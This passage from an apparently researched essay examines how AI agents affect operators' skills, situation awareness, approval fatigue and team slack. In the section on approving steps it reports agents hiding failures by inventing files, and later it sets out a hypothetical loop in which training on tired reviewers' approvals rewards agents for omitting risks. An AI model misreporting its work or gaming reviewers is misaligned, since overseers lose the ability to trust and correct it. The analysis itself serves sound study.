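The twelve people in the upper half of the table averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the lower half averaged about 69%, slightly better than the group without AI. So the average loss seems to come from about half of the AI users. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Stronger programmers, who would have scored well anyway, may be more inclined to ask about concepts.

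More than half of the participants had coded for at least seven years, so they were experienced programmers learning a new library, Trio. The researchers told participants to work fast, paid them a flat fee and tested them within the hour. None of them would need Trio in their job the next day, and the experiment can't show whether the slower learners would have caught up after a month of using it. Shen and Tamkin did not test a coding agent, but they expect one to do more harm than their chat assistant, because people have to think to write a question. Some of their participants spent several minutes composing one.

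### School students with a chatbot and with a tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school over one term. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their books and notes, with an open chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a guided tutor. Both AI tools ran on GPT-4, but the tutor's instructions included the correct solution and common student mistakes. The researchers also instructed it to ask for the student's own work first and then give hints, never the full answer.

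During practice, students with only books scored about 28 out of 100. Those with the open chatbot scored 48% higher, at about 42, and those with the guided tutor scored 127% higher, at about 65. In the exam, the tutor group did about the same as the book group, while the chatbot group scored 17% lower.

Shen and Tamkin also report a "17%" loss, but the two figures measure different things. The students' 17% is a relative fall, equal to about five marks out of 100 or 0.2 standard deviations. The programmers' gap was about three times as large in marks.

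The students with the open chatbot seem to have copied its answers without following them closely enough to be misled by its mistakes. Their messages also suggest this, since most just asked for the solution. The chatbot got 51% of the practice problems right when the researchers tested it, so it could have taught the students bad maths. In that case, they should have done worst on the exam problems that matched its faulty reasoning, but Bastani and colleagues found no sign of that.

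Students with the open chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly believed it had improved their exam results. Some of Shen and Tamkin's AI users wrote afterwards that they had felt lazy or still had gaps in their understanding, but a supervisor probably can't rely on newcomers to report what they have failed to learn.

The tutor prevented the harm but didn't improve the students' exam performance. Unlike the chatbot, it had accurate answers and refused to hand them over, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference protected the students. It also depended on teachers who had already solved every problem. A company could build a similar tutor for familiar faults, but not for surprises, because nobody can write their solutions in advance.

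### Support workers when the AI goes down

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 workers who answered customers' questions by text chat for a large software firm. At different times, the firm gave them an AI tool that followed each chat and suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. With the tool, workers solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced gained around 30%. Workers with two months in the job did as well with the tool as those with more than six months did without it.

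These newcomers might have been relying on the tool without learning from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by looking at outages of a few minutes to a few hours, when a technical fault stopped the suggestions. Workers still finished their chats faster than they had before the firm introduced the tool. After one month with the tool, they were not much faster during outages than before its introduction, but after three months they were. Workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved most during outages, and those who had often ignored them did not improve.

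This is serious evidence against the idea that AI help always stunts newcomers. It covers thousands of people doing their jobs over months, and the outages provided an unplanned test of how they performed without the tool. But the outage data showed only how long chats took, not whether workers solved the customer's problem, and someone who has learned a stock of good phrases will type faster whether or not they understand the product. The estimates are also noisy. Chats were an estimated 15% to 25% shorter during outages, against 10% to 15% when the tool was working, and it would be odd if people worked faster without help than with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that workers may have had different kinds of chats during outages.

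The tool also helped with unfamiliar problems. It shortened chats by 15% on the topics a worker had met least often and by 10% on those they had met most. A newcomer with such a tool can therefore cope with problems well outside their own experience, which is some of what an operator needs. But when rarity was measured across the whole firm, the benefit was greatest for moderately rare topics. It was smaller for the very rarest, where the AI had few past chats to learn from, and surprises are even rarer than those.

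### What could reconcile the results

In the support centre, the workers who followed the AI most closely learned the most, but among the programmers, those who relied on it most learned the least. The two groups got different kinds of help. The support tool suggested a sentence, and the worker decided whether to send it. Workers used only 38% of the suggestions on average, and even on normal days the tool made none in 30% to 40% of chats. Support workers therefore kept practising unaided and had to judge what the tool gave them, while programmers who asked for the whole solution did neither.

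The feedback also differed. A support worker who tries a suggested reply immediately sees how the customer reacts, while a programmer who pastes in working code learns that it works, but not why it works or what would have broken it.

How much newcomers learn from AI also depends on what help they had before. The support workers had only a brief weekly coaching session, in which a busy manager might just tell them to reduce their handling time, so specific advice during every chat could easily teach them more. The Turkish students, by contrast, already had a teacher and a textbook. Similarly, an agent that explains itself might well teach more to an on-call newcomer who used to get a thousand-line manual and no help at night than to one who used to sit beside a patient senior engineer.

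Some difficulties also teach nothing useful. In a pilot of the programming experiment, 40% of the people without AI did not finish in time because they got stuck on ordinary Python problems such as formatting text. These problems had nothing to do with Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about them to the main study. An assistant that handles such problems may leave people more time for the difficulties they need to work through.

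Good explanations from an AI can teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 participants on maths problems. Those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got none. They also did better than people with hints written by human tutors, though that difference could be chance. ChatGPT wrote worked solutions for participants to learn from and did not do their exercises for them.

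All these explanations were proposed after the results were known. The studies differ in the people, the subject, the length and the test all at once, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in the effect of AI by type of learning task or by how long the students used it, which is a reason for caution about some of these explanations. These factors may matter less than they seem to, or the underlying studies may have been too few or too varied to show a difference. The explanation based on the type of help has the most direct support, because Bastani and colleagues varied the help while holding the model, the school and the exam constant.

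Newcomers whose agent closes events by itself are much more like the programmers who handed over their code than like the support workers. They don't choose among suggestions or see how the system reacts to each one, and they often don't know that anything happened.

### Trainee surgeons and the robot

These experiments last from an hour to a few months, and in all of them the newcomer is at least given the task. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at UC Santa Barbara, studied surgery, where robots left trainees with little to do. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), he spent two years comparing robotic and traditional surgery at five sites and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more teaching hospitals in the United States.

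In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs other hands in the wound, so trainees start by holding tissue aside and take on more of the operation as they improve. Beane found that this still worked well. Surgical robots are not autonomous, but a surgeon steering the instruments from a console can do most of the operation alone. The senior surgeon no longer needs the trainee, and handing over the console means a slower operation by a less skilled person. UC Santa Barbara quotes Beane as saying that trainees "get ten to twenty times less practice", which is his estimate from fieldwork of time spent practicing, not of how skilled the trainees became.

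In his doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, Beane describes how the trainees who did become competent used methods that their profession discouraged. They specialised in robotic surgery earlier than they were supposed to, rehearsed away from the patient, and struggled through parts of operations with too little supervision. He calls this "shadow learning", and argues that each practice let the trainee progress but also harmed the profession in ways that nobody had intended. In The Conversation, he wrote that only a minority of trainees found alternatives that worked.

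Another chapter of the thesis describes experienced teams that occasionally had to operate with an unreliable, badly maintained robot. Their patients did just as well as those treated with a good one. Beane credits the extra work that staff did to compensate, much of which others neither saw nor valued. The staff who made these everyday adjustments could draw on long experience, and the study does not show how a team trained mainly on the robot would have managed.

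Fieldwork of this kind can show how a training system breaks down in more detail than an experiment can, but it can't measure how much worse the average surgeon became. The robot is also a remote-controlled tool, with no AI that diagnoses or decides. The incentive to leave juniors out still carries over to AI agents. A senior engineer used to give a junior colleague the small faults because somebody had to fix them, and this trained the junior without taking extra time. If an agent fixes them sooner, the senior engineer has to set aside time for training that visibly takes away from other work, so the apprenticeship can stop without anyone deciding to end it.

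### The first people to start work with agents

There is still no direct evidence on junior engineers or clinicians who began their careers with agents. The nearest clinical evidence is the Norwegian colonoscopy study, which found no clear lasting gain or loss among its less experienced participants. But they were already practising doctors, and the tool only marked growths on a screen.

Researchers have begun to look for signs of this in larger populations. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compared how different cohorts of learners practise and found a difference in style of the kind that AI help would produce. Neither differences in skill nor established users taking up AI explained it. The paper states that this does not prove AI caused the difference. Its causal evidence comes from Shen and Tamkin's one-hour experiment, so it does not independently confirm their finding.

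*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones, and concludes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding skills at scale. It reports that students score far higher on assignments where they can use AI than on supervised exams where they can't, but notes that the two also differ in format, stakes and timing, so AI may not be the reason for the gap.

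A convincing study would follow two groups of new staff for several years, one working with agents and one without, and then give both the same unfamiliar problems to solve alone. Keeping the second group away from AI would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of those supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter still did, and the researchers had to move to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings to get a group that complied.

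## Losing track of how the system is behaving now

Operators usually lose skills over months, but their knowledge of what a system is doing can go out of date within hours. Suppose an AI agent spends the night restarting a program that keeps running out of memory. It also moves some of the program's traffic to a second data centre and raises a limit on database connections. At noon the next day the database slows down. The engineer on call is as skilled as she was the day before, but she thinks all the traffic is still going to the first data centre. If she had made the changes herself, she might have found the cause in a minute.

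A refresher course would not help an operator who only lacks information about what happened last night. She can get it by reading logs and checking settings, if the incident leaves her time.

### Working storage and situation awareness

Plant operators used to come in early to build up this knowledge, which Bainbridge called "working storage". It is more complex than the short-term memory that holds a telephone number. In her account, operators remember few raw readings and mostly keep the results of their earlier predictions and decisions, such as a prediction that a tank will need attention in an hour.

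The harm from lacking working storage depends on how fast the trouble develops. Bainbridge noted that when a plant fails within seconds and without warning, even a fully informed operator cannot react in time, so the plant needs an automatic response. When the process can safely wait several minutes, the operator can work out what is happening before acting. Working storage matters most when an operator who already knows the state of the system could act in time but one who has to find out could not. An online shop that stops taking payments is in roughly this position, since it loses money while its engineers find out what changed.

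Later researchers have mostly used the term situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding the relevant state of one's surroundings. They often measure it by pausing a simulation and asking people about its current state.

Operators keep this picture more up to date by acting on a system than by watching it. An operator who is about to open a valve has to check the level first and then expects it to change by a certain amount, so if it doesn't, she knows at once that something is wrong. Somebody watching the same screen has made no prediction, so the reading may mean nothing to him. Bainbridge noticed that even in manual work, operators spot odd behaviour in the variables they use to control the process, but may be as poor as any other monitor at noticing changes in the rest. She also thought that people who follow a computer's advice respond more slowly, and in a less integrated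 way, than people who work out the steps themselves.

Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. The agent's restarts could hide a worsening fault in the same way. If the program needs one restart a night in March and one an hour in June, the service may look healthy throughout. An engineer doing the restarts by hand would have become fed up and looked for the cause.

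Studies of driving support the distinction between acting and watching. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University experiment in which people using automated driving systems recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand, and overestimated their own awareness and readiness to respond. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, reports that awareness gets worse than in manual driving when drivers use their freed attention for other tasks. An engineer who works on something else while an agent handles the alarms is in a similar position.

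### Better on ordinary days, worse when the automation fails

The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder. The best-known attempt to measure this trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) later defended it against critics. DOA stands for degree of automation.

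Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. A system counts as more automated if it does more at a given stage of the work or takes over later stages. The four stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a machine might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug through a pump.

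The original studies rarely reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. It ranked the versions within each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed, treating versions as tied if they did not differ significantly. It then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
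|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Tau measures how consistently performance got better or worse, not by how much, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean that people did a third worse after a breakdown. The evidence of harm is also weaker than the evidence of benefit. The falls in awareness and in performance after a breakdown were statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance. Awareness fell in five of the experiments that measured it, did not change in four and rose in two.

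The damage seemed to be concentrated where automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that point, tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. One explanation is that choosing an action keeps people aware of the system's state. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from one research group. The pattern was also looked for only after the overall results were known. It is a reasonable hypothesis about agents that choose and make adjustments themselves, but the −0.90 deserves little weight.

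### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected mainly that the meta-analysis provided little evidence about professionals. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. In the experiment with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation made no difference to any measure. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the findings might hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but saw almost no support for them in complex work.

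Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported a test of their own in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Software helped them through the procedures, with three degrees of automation as well as a manual version. The crews' situation awareness rose as the automation increased. Their workload did not fall, and they did not handle failures any worse.

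Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve failed in the simulator while the software kept working, and working software may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews' own ratings suggested they felt more out of the loop with more automation. The study had eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, possibly too few to detect a difference in handling failures, and it did not measure routine performance.

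Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). Endsley (2024), whose work on situation awareness informs much of this research, called their claim unsupported. Tao (2021) tested computerised emergency procedures for nuclear plants and got results closer to those of the meta-analysis. With a high level of automation, operators performed well and had less mental work, but their situation awareness fell.

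The nuclear experiment still shows that professionals can work with a good deal of automation without an obvious loss, at least while it functions properly. The objection about the valve matters less for surprises than for the lumberjack effect, because many surprises start in the plant or the software service while the automation works as designed. A faulty valve is a fair, if mild, example of such a surprise. Nobody has tested in a realistic control room how crews cope when the automation itself misleads them, as an agent that misdiagnosed a fault would. Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex work.

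### Approving one step after another

Companies often guard against an agent acting wrongly by making it ask for permission, which turns the operator into an approver. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people who repeatedly click to let an agent continue tend to stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which they call approval fatigue. It is a position paper with no experiment of its own on how often this happens.

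In the invented on-call team, the agent resolved 368 familiar events a year. If it asked for approval 12 times per event and one request in 200 was a mistake, each of the eight engineers would answer 552 requests a year, about three of them wrong. An engineer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.5% of the time. Checking every request properly would mean watching for something that almost never happens, which Bainbridge thought people could not do for long.

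An engineer who reviews an agent's requests attentively may still learn little about the system. When the agent asks to restart a program, she can judge whether the restart is safe without knowing why the program failed. To understand the whole repair, she would have to follow the agent's reasoning, the tools it chose, the settings it passed to them and every change of plan. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this material is long, arrives quickly and may be spread across several components. They also cite evidence of anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. An engineer who reads the agent's diagnosis first may therefore never form the independent view that would reveal a mismatch.

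Checking a computer's work can also cancel out the benefit of its help. Bainbridge described a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with computer aid because the operator made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

The most direct evidence about agents comes from software development. Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose study Mitchell and colleagues summarise, looked at experienced developers overseeing coding agents. The developers took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming code was correct if it passed its automated tests. They also became mentally distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. Despite their experience, they could still rely too much on the agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language.

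These shortcuts are sensible most of the time, and no developer could read everything. But the operator needs to know what the agent did, and a plan describes only what it meant to do. If an agent plans to restart one program, but the restart hangs and the agent stops two others to free it, an engineer who read only the plan now has a wrong picture of all three. Agents can also misreport their work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach.

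The study describes how developers supervise but doesn't measure how they would cope with a surprise. Developers usually have time to reread the code before releasing it, while operators may be dealing with a system that is already failing. The same distance might therefore harm operators more, though nobody seems to have compared the two groups.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned when to trust a search engine. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference is real, but engineers may still learn which kinds of request need careful checking. That would help more with familiar mistakes than with new ones.

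Better displays of what the agent is doing and why may not solve the problem. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that making automation more transparent helped operators when it controlled individual components, but not in a third experiment, where it carried out the steps of a procedure. They warned against assuming that the principle extends to "agent-oriented automation". They wrote before today's AI agents existed, but an agent that makes adjustments is much closer to the automation in the third experiment.

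### Summaries and incident reports

When nobody has time to follow an agent step by step, people read its summaries instead. Great Circle, an incident-management consultancy, argued in June 2026 that routine operations work also kept engineers' knowledge of their systems up to date, and that engineers lose that benefit when AI tools take over the work. An engineer who built, tuned and repaired a deployment pipeline (the series of steps that puts new code into service) knows its weak points. If she then leaves it to an AI for six months, her knowledge may be six months out of date. If the company also uses AI during an incident to summarise the discussion or draft status reports, the responders miss another chance to catch up.

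Great Circle's clearest example predates AI agents. A tool that automatically adds servers starts so many at once that their requests overwhelm the database. The new servers time out before they are ready, the tool tries again, and the cycle repeats. Engineers can break the cycle only if they understand how the service scales, which none of them has had to think about since the tool was introduced. The consultancy has no data on how often this happens, and it has an interest in the problem being serious because it sells help with incidents. It doesn't recommend giving up the tools.

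Large systems make this harder because no one person understands the whole. In Surfing Complexity's *Synthesis is harder than analysis*, former Netflix engineer Lorin Hochstein explains that companies split software into components so that each team has to understand only its own. The hardest incidents come from unexpected interactions between components, and responders have to combine their partial knowledge while the system is failing. They learn how the parts normally fit together largely from earlier troubleshooting, so an agent that handles the smaller cross-team faults would leave them fewer chances to learn it.

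On Surfing Complexity, Hochstein also says that he dreads a future in which language models write incident reports, because people often discover that they don't understand something only when they try to explain it. He doesn't object to using a model for the tedious work of collecting logs and messages. But if a model writes the report, nobody has to check whether the explanation fits the evidence. The model might invent a connection between two systems or miss one that mattered, and a reader who wasn't involved would find the account plausible.

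Hochstein considers using AI to write incident reports more dangerous than using it to write code or diagnose a fault. Faulty code tends to fail its tests, and a wrong diagnosis does not end the incident, but a wrong report has no such check. The error may go unnoticed for a year, until a similar fault occurs and the engineers relying on the report find that the dependency it describes does not exist.

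Hochstein argues from experience and offers no measurements. His argument is strongest for the people who would have written the incident report. Everyone else always learned about the incident by reading, so for them the change matters only if the model's account is less accurate than a tired engineer's. For small faults that never used to get a report, a model's summary is better than no record. Having a model write the report looks worst for large, unusual incidents, where the writer learns the most and the model is most likely to leave out what people knew but never wrote down. Hochstein expects models to miss this because they will not talk to the people involved.

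### Could weak approval train agents to be easy to approve?

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that tired approvers could also change the agents. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and judge agents partly by how often they complete tasks and how often users object. Approval from an alert person is some evidence that a plan was good, but approval from a tired person may mean only that the plan was easy to read. A developer who counts both as success will train the next version to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that people can skim. People will check these plans even less carefully, so the developer will learn even less from the next round of approvals.

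This can happen without any developer intending it, because the developer measures approval but wants correct action that somebody has checked. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score by exploiting a gap between what is measured and what is wanted. Here, the system would be exploiting the human reviewer.

A hypothetical example shows how tired reviewers could lead training to reward an agent for leaving out risks. Suppose the agent can offer a candid plan that lists the risks or a smooth one that omits them. Alert reviewers approve 90% of candid plans and 50% of smooth ones. Tired reviewers approve 70% of candid plans, because they put off long ones, and 95% of smooth ones. Under these assumptions, training on approvals favours candid plans when only a few reviewers are tired, but favours smooth plans once tired reviewers make up more than about 62% of the total.

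Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop, and nobody has measured it. They support its parts with separate findings. For instance, people trust and prefer models that flatter them, and users gave good ratings to conversations with the chatbot Claude that left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. Both findings concern chatbots, and neither shows that agents have learned to write plans that tired operators will approve.

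The loop depends on what developers train on. If they use approvals from everyday work, a tired on-call team could slightly influence the next model. If they rely on automated tests or on whether the fault stayed fixed, careless approvals have less effect. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving towards feedback from other AI systems, and see this as a reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting models. The shift also weakens their loop, because the approvers' fatigue has less effect on the next model when developers train on fewer human approvals.

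## What happens to the time that agents free

An agent that takes over routine faults can leave operators out of practice and less familiar with their system, but it also frees some of their time. They can use that time to study an unfamiliar part of the system, look into an odd reading, or respond immediately when something strange happens. How agents affect a team's response to surprises therefore depends partly on how managers and workers use the time.

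### Hospitals with no spare beds

In *The theory of graceful extensibility* (2018), Woods uses the term *capacity for manoeuvre* for the range of responses that a team, or any other unit, still has available. Each demand uses up some of this capacity. A unit with none left is saturated, and the next demand, however small, makes it fail or hand the problem to somebody else. For an on-call team, this capacity includes uncommitted hours, work that can wait and colleagues it can call in. A team's output is little guide to its remaining capacity, because a team with 40 spare hours a week and a team with none may perform equally well until something unusual happens.

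*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes what happens when a whole hospital becomes saturated. The title is slang from nuclear power, where a boiler is manageable while it holds both steam and water but becomes hazardous and hard to control once water fills it completely. Hospital departments normally have some spare capacity to help each other. If intensive care is full, for example, the recovery room can look after a patient for a while.

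At a large American hospital, staff finishing a routine operation could not move their patient to the recovery room because it was full. One patient there was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough to move to an ordinary ward, but a man who was ready to go home was still in the ward bed because the relative picking him up was late. The hospital stayed full for about five weeks, and senior managers began making decisions about individual beds.

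Staff also hid the little spare capacity that remained. They might claim an empty bed was still being cleaned, or keep a recovered patient in intensive care to save the bed for someone due for surgery. This helped their unit but kept the hospital full.

Cook and Rasmussen argue that going solid makes accidents more likely, harder to foresee and harder to recover from. They base this on a few cases and a theoretical model, and say there is little research in the area. They also acknowledge that running at full capacity can be profitable because it spreads a hospital's fixed costs over more patients.

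### The law of stretched systems

Hospitals lost their spare capacity partly because better management and information systems let them run with less of it. This fits the law of stretched systems, which holds that organisations tend to use improvements to produce more or work faster. Woods (2002) wrote in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* that every system is "stretched to operate at its capacity" and that people exploit any improvement to reach a new intensity of activity.

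The law began as a remark the organisational consultant Larry Hirschhorn made in 1997, and Cook, Woods and a colleague quoted it the next year in a report on patient safety. Woods adds that other researchers, including Rasmussen, had noticed the pattern. Woods's most detailed evidence comes from a 1996 history of the Gulf War by Cordesman and Wagner. Much of the equipment was designed to reduce fatigue and simplify tasks, but commanders used it to ask more of the people operating it. Woods replaced the military terms in the passage with general ones and said it could have come from a study of health care or air traffic control.

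This evidence supports a common tendency, but not a law like those in physics. The examples come from fields such as war and hospital care, where one would expect people to be overstretched, and Woods does not say how often organisations kept the time they saved. The law also includes no measure of capacity, so its defenders could call almost any busy organisation stretched. Woods attributes the effect to pressure for performance and efficiency, which suggests the effect should be weaker where that pressure is weaker.

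In a 2025 interview on Counter Errorism's *Episode 15*, Woods explained the law in terms of managers' choices, saying that leaders rarely use a new technology to lower the workload or create a buffer. Researchers can compare this claim with what companies do when they adopt AI.

### A company that asked for twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests written by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

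In early 2025, the average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026, that had risen to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The median request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. They were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, but it rose when each developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers estimate that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level.

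Much of the burden fell on the reviewers. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved twice as many others without comment.

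Code review is one way engineers learn about code they did not write, so this company may have increased its output by giving up some of the knowledge its engineers would need in an incident. The company's chosen measure, the count of merged requests, did not show any such loss. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but the researchers warn that this measure does not capture incidents or hard-to-maintain code.

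The case cannot show that people fill freed time without being asked, because the company asked for more output. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of AI's effect is uncertain. The company was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit spending on the tools, and He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound. The case still shows how a gain at one stage of work can use up the slack at the next.

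### More work without an order

*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026; reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership) reports on an eight-month study of a US technology company with about 200 employees, which offered AI tools but did not require their use. The researchers observed people at work two days a week, followed internal communication channels and held more than 40 interviews.

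Employees worked faster and took on more kinds of work, often without being asked. Product managers and designers began writing code, and people absorbed tasks that might once have justified hiring someone. They sent prompts during lunch or just before leaving their desks, so their breaks felt less restful. They also ran several tasks at once and kept checking the AI's progress. Engineers had to correct colleagues' AI-written code and coach them, often in response to informal requests, which added to their workload.

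In an interview with Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's business school, Ye described how this can reinforce itself. People can do more, so they produce more. Their colleagues and managers come to expect the higher output, which pushes people to take on still more.

This is better evidence for the law than the mandate study, because nobody had set a target. However, it covers one small company, and the article gives no comparison group or figures for hours worked. Ranganathan and Ye also published while the research was still in progress. They warn that overwork can impair judgment and cause errors, which would harm a team's response to a surprise even if the team had the time to respond.

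Neither study followed a team whose main job was operations. Such a team can't choose to take on more outages the way a programmer can choose to write more features, but a manager might give it more services to look after or move some of its people to product work. In *Why this stuff is hard*, a talk about software operations, Hochstein argues that pressure to deliver features makes it difficult to build up capacity or find time to reflect.

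### When freed time goes to harder work

Some of the time freed in these companies went to harder work. In the company with the mandate, developers' bug fixes rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Fixing a bug can teach an engineer how a system fails, but by the end AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests, so the engineers may have learned little from those fixes. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code. They cite earlier observational studies in which developers with AI moved effort towards core coding.

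The designers and product managers who started coding may also have learned something about parts of the product they had never touched. If so, the company has more people who can help in an incident. As with the programmers learning Trio, how much they learned probably depends on whether they left all the coding to the AI. The support workers, at least, seem to have learned from their tool while handling more customers.

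Harder work can build expertise, but it does not by itself provide slack. An engineer who spends her freed hours redesigning a database has slack only if she can put the redesign aside when a surprise comes.

### A team with 240 hours

Suppose a six-person operations team has 240 working hours a week and 200 hours of work. An agent takes on 150 hours of that work, leaving 50 for people. The company can keep the team and leave the freed time open, keep the team and fill that time with 150 hours of new duties, or cut the team to 60 hours, the equivalent of one and a half people. If a surprise then requires 60 hours of work, only the first option leaves enough spare time to handle it.

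| Team using the agent | Hours available | People's usual work | Shortfall if the agent keeps running | Shortfall if the agent is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full team, time left open | 240 | 50 | None (130 hours to spare) | 20 |
| Full team, 150 hours of new duties | 240 | 200 | 20 | 170 |
| Team cut to 60 hours | 60 | 50 | 50 | 200 |

With the agent down, the team has 260 hours of work, its original 200 plus 60 for the surprise. The full team is 20 hours short and can cover the gap with a little over three hours of overtime per person. In the reduced team, each full-time person would have to work 173 hours that week, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

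The team with new duties does almost as badly only if those duties cannot wait. If they are tasks like writing tools or tidying old code, the team can drop them for a week and is again only 20 hours short. A company can therefore keep a reserve without paying anyone to sit idle, as long as the team can stop enough of its work at short notice.

The figures also assume that people can do the agent's 150 hours of work as quickly as they did before they had the agent. If lack of practice made that work take 20% longer, every shortfall in the last column would grow by 30 hours.

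How often a surprise coincides with an agent failure depends on whether the two have a common cause. Suppose the team faces a surprise in five weeks of the year and the agent is down for one. If the two are unrelated, they fall in the same week about once in ten years. But an agent that uses the same network, cloud provider or login system as the service it manages may fail along with it. If every agent failure came with a surprise, the team would face both in the same week every year.

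### Paying for a reserve

The most direct protection is to employ enough people to cover for the agent. In the example, keeping the full team means employing four and a half more people than the reduced team, which costs $675,000 a year at an assumed $150,000 each. If the bad week comes once in ten years, the company spends $6.75 million per bad week, which makes sense only if the extra staff prevent a larger loss. If it comes every year, they have to prevent a loss of only $675,000 each time.

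If the agent keeps running during a surprise, a smaller reserve is enough. Adding 50 hours a week to the reduced team would close the gap and cost about $190,000 a year.

Managers can also protect some hours from new work. Ranganathan and Ye recommend uninterrupted blocks of time, short pauses before major decisions and regular time for colleagues to talk, though they did not test whether these help. They want to prevent overload, but a team can also use protected hours in an emergency and could spend some of them on drills in quiet weeks. Protecting four hours a week for each of the six people would set aside 24 hours, or 10% of the team's time.

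Those hours may be hard to defend. Cook and Rasmussen observe that it is difficult to keep resisting economic pressure while a system seems to be running well, and with a good agent it will seem to be running well most weeks. Managers at least know about an official reserve, unlike the beds that hospital staff hid from each other.

Teams can also agree to lend each other staff. According to Woods's theory, no unit can have enough capacity by itself, so each depends partly on its neighbours. Suppose four teams like the one in the example each cut to 60 hours and share a reserve of 200 hours, or five people. The reserve could cover any one team's worst week, whereas keeping all four at full strength would take 18 extra people. But if all four use the same agent and it fails, they have 800 hours of ordinary work and only 440 hours of staff time, even without a surprise. Borrowed staff also need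 to know the other team's system, and keeping up that knowledge takes time away from their own work.

There are good reasons not to pay for any of this. A hospital that keeps beds empty treats fewer patients, and some people may be harmed while they wait. A company might get more protection for its money by using a simpler system or adding a second agent from another supplier, provided the two agents don't fail together. Reserve staff are also of little use if they can no longer do the work.

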